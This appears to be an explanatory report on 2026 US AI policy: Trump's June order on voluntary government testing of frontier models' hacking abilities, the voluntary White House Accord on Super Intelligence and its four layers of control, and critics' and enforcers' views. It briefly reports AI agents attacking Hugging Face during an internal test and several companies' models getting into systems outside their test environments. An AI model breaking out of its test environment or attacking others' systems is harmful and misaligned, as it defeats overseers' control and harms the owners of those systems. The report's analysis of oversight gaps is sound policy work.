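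The order singled out a Colorado law for supposedly making companies "embed ideological bias" in their models. Colorado has since replaced that law with one that relies on existing civil rights laws. The White House can count this as a success, though it's unclear how much the order contributed. A president can sue a state or try to withhold federal funding but can't repeal state laws, and New York's and Illinois's laws on frontier developers are still due to take effect in January 2027.

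### Why Trump cancelled the May signing

The White House changed direction in the spring of 2026, partly because of Anthropic's model Mythos. Anthropic had said the model was too dangerous to release to the public, according to Cameron in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (2026). Officials drafted an order to give the government an early look at such models, and some publicly compared the idea to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines.

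In late May the White House invited AI executives to the Oval Office to watch Trump sign an AI executive order, then called off the ceremony. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) describes an overnight pressure campaign by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and David Sacks, who reportedly dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted". Trump said he didn't want a "blocker" getting in the way of the American lead over China.

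He signed a nearly identical order on June 2. The biggest known change cut the government's maximum period of early access to a model from 90 days to 30. National Law Review (2026) attributes the changes to disagreements inside the administration over timing. Amodei has said that the top American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, so a 90-day hold could erase most of a company's lead, while a 30-day hold would erase much less.

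The shorter period also leaves less time to find problems. METR's study of how fast Anthropic was progressing took about 11 weeks, which fits within 90 days but not 30. Testing whether a model can break into computers is probably quicker, especially if officials have the tests ready.

### The June order, step by step

The part of the White House's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026) that deals with frontier models gave officials 60 days to set up this process:

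1. Several agencies develop a classified test of how well AI models can attack computer systems, and choose a threshold.
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is working on reaches the threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, decides after consulting other officials.
3. If the model does, it becomes a "covered frontier model". The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
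4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, which could include companies that run critical infrastructure. They get the model early so that they can use it to strengthen their defences.

Every step that involves a developer is voluntary. The order states that nothing in this part authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. So the NSA can label a model dangerous, but the label alone doesn't allow anyone to stop its release.

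The government's promise not to create a licence protects companies less than it seems to, because the clause limits only what officials can do under this part of the order. A later clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers. The Commerce Department relied on such powers that same month when it used export controls against Anthropic, which showed that the government could block a model without a licence requirement.

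The process would also have gaps even if every company took part. The test covers only hacking, so the ability to help make a biological weapon would not make a model a covered frontier model. The period of access depends on a planned release, so a developer might not yet have shown the government a model that it is still testing internally. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were part of an internal test of this kind, before any release.

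The order also gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse where agencies and companies would coordinate finding and fixing software flaws. It required the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. These measures may prove more useful than the voluntary tests, because stronger defences help against any model, including one whose developer has had no contact with the government.

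### Too weak or too strong

Microsoft and Anthropic called the order an important step. Ferren, in *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*, saw it as a change of course by an administration that had resisted regulating AI, but thought much more work was needed. Bernie Sanders said it "does almost nothing to protect Americans". An article in Just Security made a similar complaint in more detail. It called the classified test worthwhile but objected that a voluntary system can't "bind the developer who would rather not be bound".

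Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, had the opposite worry. Lennett quotes him criticizing the "continuing fiction of 'voluntarism'" and warning that vague orders let officials extend their control to other matters, including what AI models may say. A company that needs federal contracts or export permission may feel unable to refuse a voluntary request.

Both complaints can be right, because the government has a lot of informal power over companies that want something from it but little reliable power over those that don't. A law with clear duties and a right of appeal would address both, and the FRONTIER Act is roughly an attempt at such a law.

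### The framework that the public couldn't read

On August 3, two days after the 60-day deadline, an official confirmed that the administration had finished the voluntary framework. According to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, the official gave no details of its contents but said companies would discuss it at the White House the next day.

Five weeks later, 28 organisations, ranging from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the left-leaning Center for American Progress, asked Trump to publish the White House AI framework. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) accepted that the government might need to keep some of it secret. But it argued that officials with early access to the most powerful models might also restrict everyone else's access, and that the public should know the rules for doing so. The organisations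 also feared that sharing the framework only with the largest companies would favour those companies, and pointed out that Congress was trying to write its own law without seeing the framework.

They had a good case, because attackers could learn something from the test questions but almost nothing from a description of who may see a model, how long a review lasts or how a developer can challenge a decision.

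Because of the secrecy, outsiders have little way to learn which companies have used the framework or whether a test changed a release. In November the commerce secretary and two other senior officials discussed the tests of unreleased models under the June order, according to a Bloomberg story carried by Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*. This suggests that some testing is happening. Under the method that Stanford's researchers used for earlier orders, this requirement would probably count as one that the White House says is complete but that public evidence doesn't confirm.

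### "We believe each company should"

By late September, after the Hugging Face attack and Amodei's call for a slowdown, Trump wanted to show that the companies were dealing with the danger. On September 29 he met industry leaders at the White House and signed the 308-word White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six of them: Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai of Google, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

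The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows. Most experts think superintelligence doesn't exist yet. Officials had 60 days, until November 28, to propose a federal definition, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The change could cause confusion in Congress, where Sanders and Casar want to ban superintelligence, because agencies may now use the same word for ordinary software such as spam filters.

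The accord describes four layers of control, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes almost in full:

- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and should stop models from getting into other people's systems.
- An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
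- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the same things.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

The list of layers comes after a sentence with the words "we believe each company should implement". Connor Martin used to be deputy director of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which negotiates binding agreements with companies when a foreign investment might threaten national security. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, he writes that any government lawyer would strike out "believe" and "should", because nobody can prove that a company has broken a commitment worded that way. He would use "will" or "shall", but he finds "will" only near the end, where the companies say they will meet regularly to set standards.

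The accord's last sentence is firmer than Martin's account suggests. In it, the signatories call the controls and audits critical and add that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", whether or not a law requires it. A signatory that never hired an auditor would have trouble reconciling that with this commitment.

But the accord gives the public almost no way to find out. The auditors report to the board committee, and nothing obliges anyone to publish what they find. The accord contains no penalties, and it had no deadlines when it was signed. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that it names neither the auditors nor an agency to supervise the companies. Yet the signatories wrote that the four layers would give the public confidence in the technology.

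### The investment reviewer's test

By law, agreements negotiated by Martin's old committee must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. He thinks the accord has promising ideas but leaves others to create the conditions for meeting that standard. The table applies these four requirements to each layer, using the text the companies signed in September.

| Layer | Effective: would it reduce the danger? | Verifiable: could outsiders tell if it existed? | Monitorable: could someone keep checking it? | Enforceable: could someone punish a failure? |
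|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Possibly, but "robust" could mean almost anything | Hardly, without definitions | Only people whom the company lets in | No |
| Internal team | Yes, if it can stop a project | They could confirm that it exists, but not how much influence it has | The board committee could | Only the company could |
| Outside auditor | Yes, with deep access and real independence | They could confirm the hiring, but not the quality of unpublished work | The auditor could, for as long as the company keeps it | No |
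| Board committee | Yes, if it can overrule the chief executive | Mostly yes | Only insiders could | Perhaps shareholders could, in court |

The outside auditor is the most effective, and the board committee is the easiest to verify. But the chain of reports ends with the committee, which is part of the company. At Meta, for example, Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes, so directors who blocked a model against his wishes might soon lose their seats.

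The companies' internal controls matter most, because the other layers exist to check them, but these controls do worst on the test. Infosecurity Magazine points out that three of the signatories, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, had already disclosed that their models got into systems outside a test environment, presumably despite controls that the companies considered robust.

Martin's deeper objection is that companies will move staff and computing power to safety only if spending another dollar there earns them as much as spending it on making models more capable. Anthropic made an operating loss of $8 billion on revenue of $4.6 billion in 2025, so it badly needs products that sell.

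Suppose a company could earn an extra $300 million by skipping a month of safety work, but skipping it would raise the chance of a serious accident by two percentage points. On financial grounds alone, the company should do the work only if an accident would cost it more than $15 billion. Lawsuits and lost customers might cost that much, but the accord adds no fine or suspension.

### What supporters and critics said

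Zuckerberg, who had helped stop the May order, called the accord "a significant positive step" in a statement quoted by The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). He thought several layers of audits should make people more confident that the technology would work as intended. Trump told reporters the accord was "morally binding" and had "a tremendous self-policing aspect".

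National Law Review makes a more independent case for the accord. Banks, manufacturers and hospitals already use outside auditors, on the principle that managers shouldn't be the only ones who judge whether their own controls work. AI also changes so quickly that a detailed government list of safeguards could soon be outdated. On this view, the accord matters because leading companies endorsed a principle that Congress could later make compulsory.

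Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, objects that the companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight (Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*). This is the most important criticism, because it would apply even if every company kept its word. A developer could set itself an easy standard, hire an auditor to confirm that it had met it, and truthfully report success. The AI governance specialist Luiza Jarovsky similarly objects in Nautilus that the accord leaves "alignment" and "robust internal controls" undefined and includes no way to measure them.

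Gary Marcus read the accord as meaning "We agree not to be regulated", "We agree not to give the public a voice" and "Trust us". The first part is unfair, since the signatories wrote that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. His complaint that they left out pacing is stronger, because the accord sets no limit on the speed of development. A company could also meet the accord's requirement for an outside evaluator with a much shallower inspection than Amodei's embedded evaluators would make.

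Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under Biden, compared the accord with social media companies' promises a decade ago to police themselves. She said it would be an "enormous mistake to repeat that playbook", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses constitution signed by AI leaders to self-police*. The first voluntary commitments on AI, which companies made to Biden's White House, are a closer precedent. Martin thinks they were more detailed than Trump's accord, and companies published only patchy evidence that they kept them.

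AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* applies the regulatory-capture argument to the accord. It argues that if Congress later made the four layers compulsory, the signatories would comply at once, because they already have safety teams, outside evaluators and board oversight. But it looks doubtful that every signatory already has all of these, since the companies later needed deadlines for forming the teams and hiring the auditors.

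### Could the FTC enforce a moral promise?

The companies signed the accord voluntarily, but Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the FTC, has pointed out that the commission could act against a company that broke its public promise. The FTC Act prohibits deceptive business practices, which can include advertising a safeguard that doesn't exist.

The FTC would have an easy case if a company falsely announced that it had hired an auditor. It would have a much harder one if a company called its controls "robust" and an accident showed otherwise, because the company could say it had sincerely believed this. The FTC would also have to show that the promise was likely to matter to customers. The enforcement Chilson describes therefore makes up for some of the accord's missing penalties, but it gives companies another reason to keep their promises vague, much as California's law does.

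The FTC also has to be willing to act. On September 30, the day after the signing, it disclosed an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible deception and risks to consumers. Marketplace's *President Trump and industry leaders agree to voluntary AI safety accord* (2026) called the two events part of a "bizarre week in tech". In *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), Baker Botts expects the FTC to demand documents and make executives testify, which would give the government information it can't get under the accord.

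Khan advised people to take the investigation with "a huge grain of salt", because Ferguson has said that Trump alone decides what the agency does. If she is right, a company on good terms with the president has less to fear from breaking its promise than one that has quarrelled with him. However, she has a political interest in doubting her successor. A lawsuit, or a public explanation for not bringing one, would be better evidence than either side's statements.

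### From the signing to the December deadlines

On October 4 Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026) reports that the director of national intelligence and the FTC chair would lead it. Its early job was to consider how existing liability laws could apply to AI companies. On November 5 the Justice Department announced its own task force. According to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), it will coordinate prosecutions, with an emphasis on misuse by foreign governments, criminal groups and fraudsters, and its impact "remains to be seen".

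In October the Super Intelligence Force warned developers to report and fix security incidents or face unspecified consequences. A month later it took a softer line. Shorouk News reports that officials at a White House meeting urged agencies to limit companies' legal liability for cyber incidents for the next 12 months, and perhaps longer, so that companies would be more willing to report them.

Australia is planning similar protection for companies that report promptly, but it would also require companies to report, while the US would not. US leniency also weakens Trump's and Sacks's argument that existing liability makes new regulation unnecessary. State officials don't have to be as lenient, and California sued OpenAI that same month.

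On December 3 officials met the signatories again and set the first dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the White House's account:

| By when | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form the internal team and hire the outside auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
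| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | "Aim to" have the board committee meet to review compliance |

The deadlines address one of the critics' complaints, although Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) still describes the accord as nonbinding. From January, a journalist or a member of Congress can ask each company to name its auditor, and a company that can't will have missed an agreed deadline. This makes the outside audit easier to verify than it was in September and gives the FTC a more definite promise to work with.

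Oddly, though, the companies must hire auditors a month before they have to finish the standards that the auditors will presumably use. They will also write those standards themselves, so Wheeler's objection still applies. The task force's chair, Jay Clayton, is working with the companies on common industry-wide standards and has said that more companies may join. Common standards would at least stop each developer from choosing the easiest test for itself, but none of the December deadlines is for finishing them.
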